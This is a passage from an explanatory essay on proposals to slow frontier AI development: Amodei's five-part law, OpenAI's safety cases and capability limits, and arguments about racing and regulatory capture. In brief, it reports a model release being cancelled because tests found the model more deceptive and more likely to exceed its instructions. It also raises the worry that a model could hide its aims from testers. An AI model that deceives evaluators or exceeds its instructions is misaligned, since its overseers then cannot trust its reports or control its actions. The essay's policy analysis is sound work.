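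In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how he would find out. This gap is serious because if careful work would cut the risk from 19% only to 9%, the planner's effort would lose her 14 points in expectation, so she should choose not to build. Amodei's conclusion depends heavily on a residual risk that he describes as very small but doesn't estimate in either essay's main argument.

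In the November essay Amodei also outlined a five-part law, summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block dangerous ones. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. An agency would set capability thresholds that companies could cross only if their safety measures had improved to match.

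The last two parts are adaptive rules. The waiting period limits what can go wrong while people study a model, and the agency could extend it if they needed longer. But 90 days may be too short to discover that a model is hiding its aims. Amodei also proposes no values for the capability thresholds, so it's hard to tell how strict the law would be.

### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies make a *safety case* before they continue training their most advanced models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used safety cases in safety-critical industries. Under OpenAI's proposal, companies would make the case earlier, before *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in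 which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

Under the proposal described in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the safety case, and any of them could veto the training. If nobody responded to a serious safety alert in time, the training would pause automatically. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use or from employee use to public release.

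A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the strong precautionary principle does, but only for one system in one setting. Requiring safety cases suits people who think AI is controllable and that developers can gather good evidence that it is. Scher and colleagues would presumably doubt that any developer could make an honest safety case for superintelligence today. If they are right, strict reviewers would reject every case, and the policy would amount to a halt.

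The main danger is that reviewers will be too lenient. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and missed serious hazards. AI companies also have strong commercial reasons to approve their own models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

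There is some evidence that OpenAI will accept an unwelcome result. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Reviewers would find it much harder to reject a model that had passed every test but might be concealing something.

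OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November) proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. The proposal assumes that control gets harder as AI improves, and argues that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This position is like agreeing with B about moderately capable systems and with A about much more capable ones.

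Such limits require a way to measure capability. OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is easy to compute, but two models that predict text equally well could differ greatly in how dangerous they are, for example if one had much more training in carrying out cyberattacks. The limits would therefore have to depend heavily on the other tests.

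### The case against slowing down

The simplest argument against slowing down is that the risk is too small to justify the cost. Given the costs above, anyone who puts the risk without an effort below 5% should prefer to build without one, however controllable AI is. LeCun's estimate is well below 5%, but the argument applies to it only if it doesn't already assume successful control.

Another argument is that slowing down would make AI harder to control. Improve the News presents the view that people need hands-on experience to develop defences against misuse, and that it makes no sense to regulate what nobody has built. Amodei used similar reasoning against a pause in 2023. He now thinks existing models give researchers plenty to study. If he is right, a slowdown would give researchers more time without depriving them of hands-on experience. People who disagree with him would have to show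 that researchers can't learn enough from these models.

Some critics worry more about who would control AI than about whether it can be controlled. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan relies on regulators whom nobody has made trustworthy, and that established companies would end up writing the rules. He could consistently believe that AI is highly controllable and still oppose the law, because a government that can block any model might use that power against its opponents or against competitors of the companies it favours.

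The argument with the most political support is that rivals won't slow down. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China. So each side suspects that a slowdown would benefit the other.

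The assumption that not building removes all the risk is wrong if rivals carry on. If one country stops while others keep building without an effort, the planner would still prefer stopping to making the effort, but only if stopping removed more than about 87% of the risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They therefore agree with the critics that stopping alone would achieve little, but conclude that the halt should be global.

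Companies face the same problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. An executive might be sure that the industry could control AI by acting together but that her own company could do little alone.

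Common rules could solve the problem if companies could check that everyone was following them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. So far they have not slowed down together. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker reports. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. For the same reason, a competitor might be tempted to use the time to catch up.
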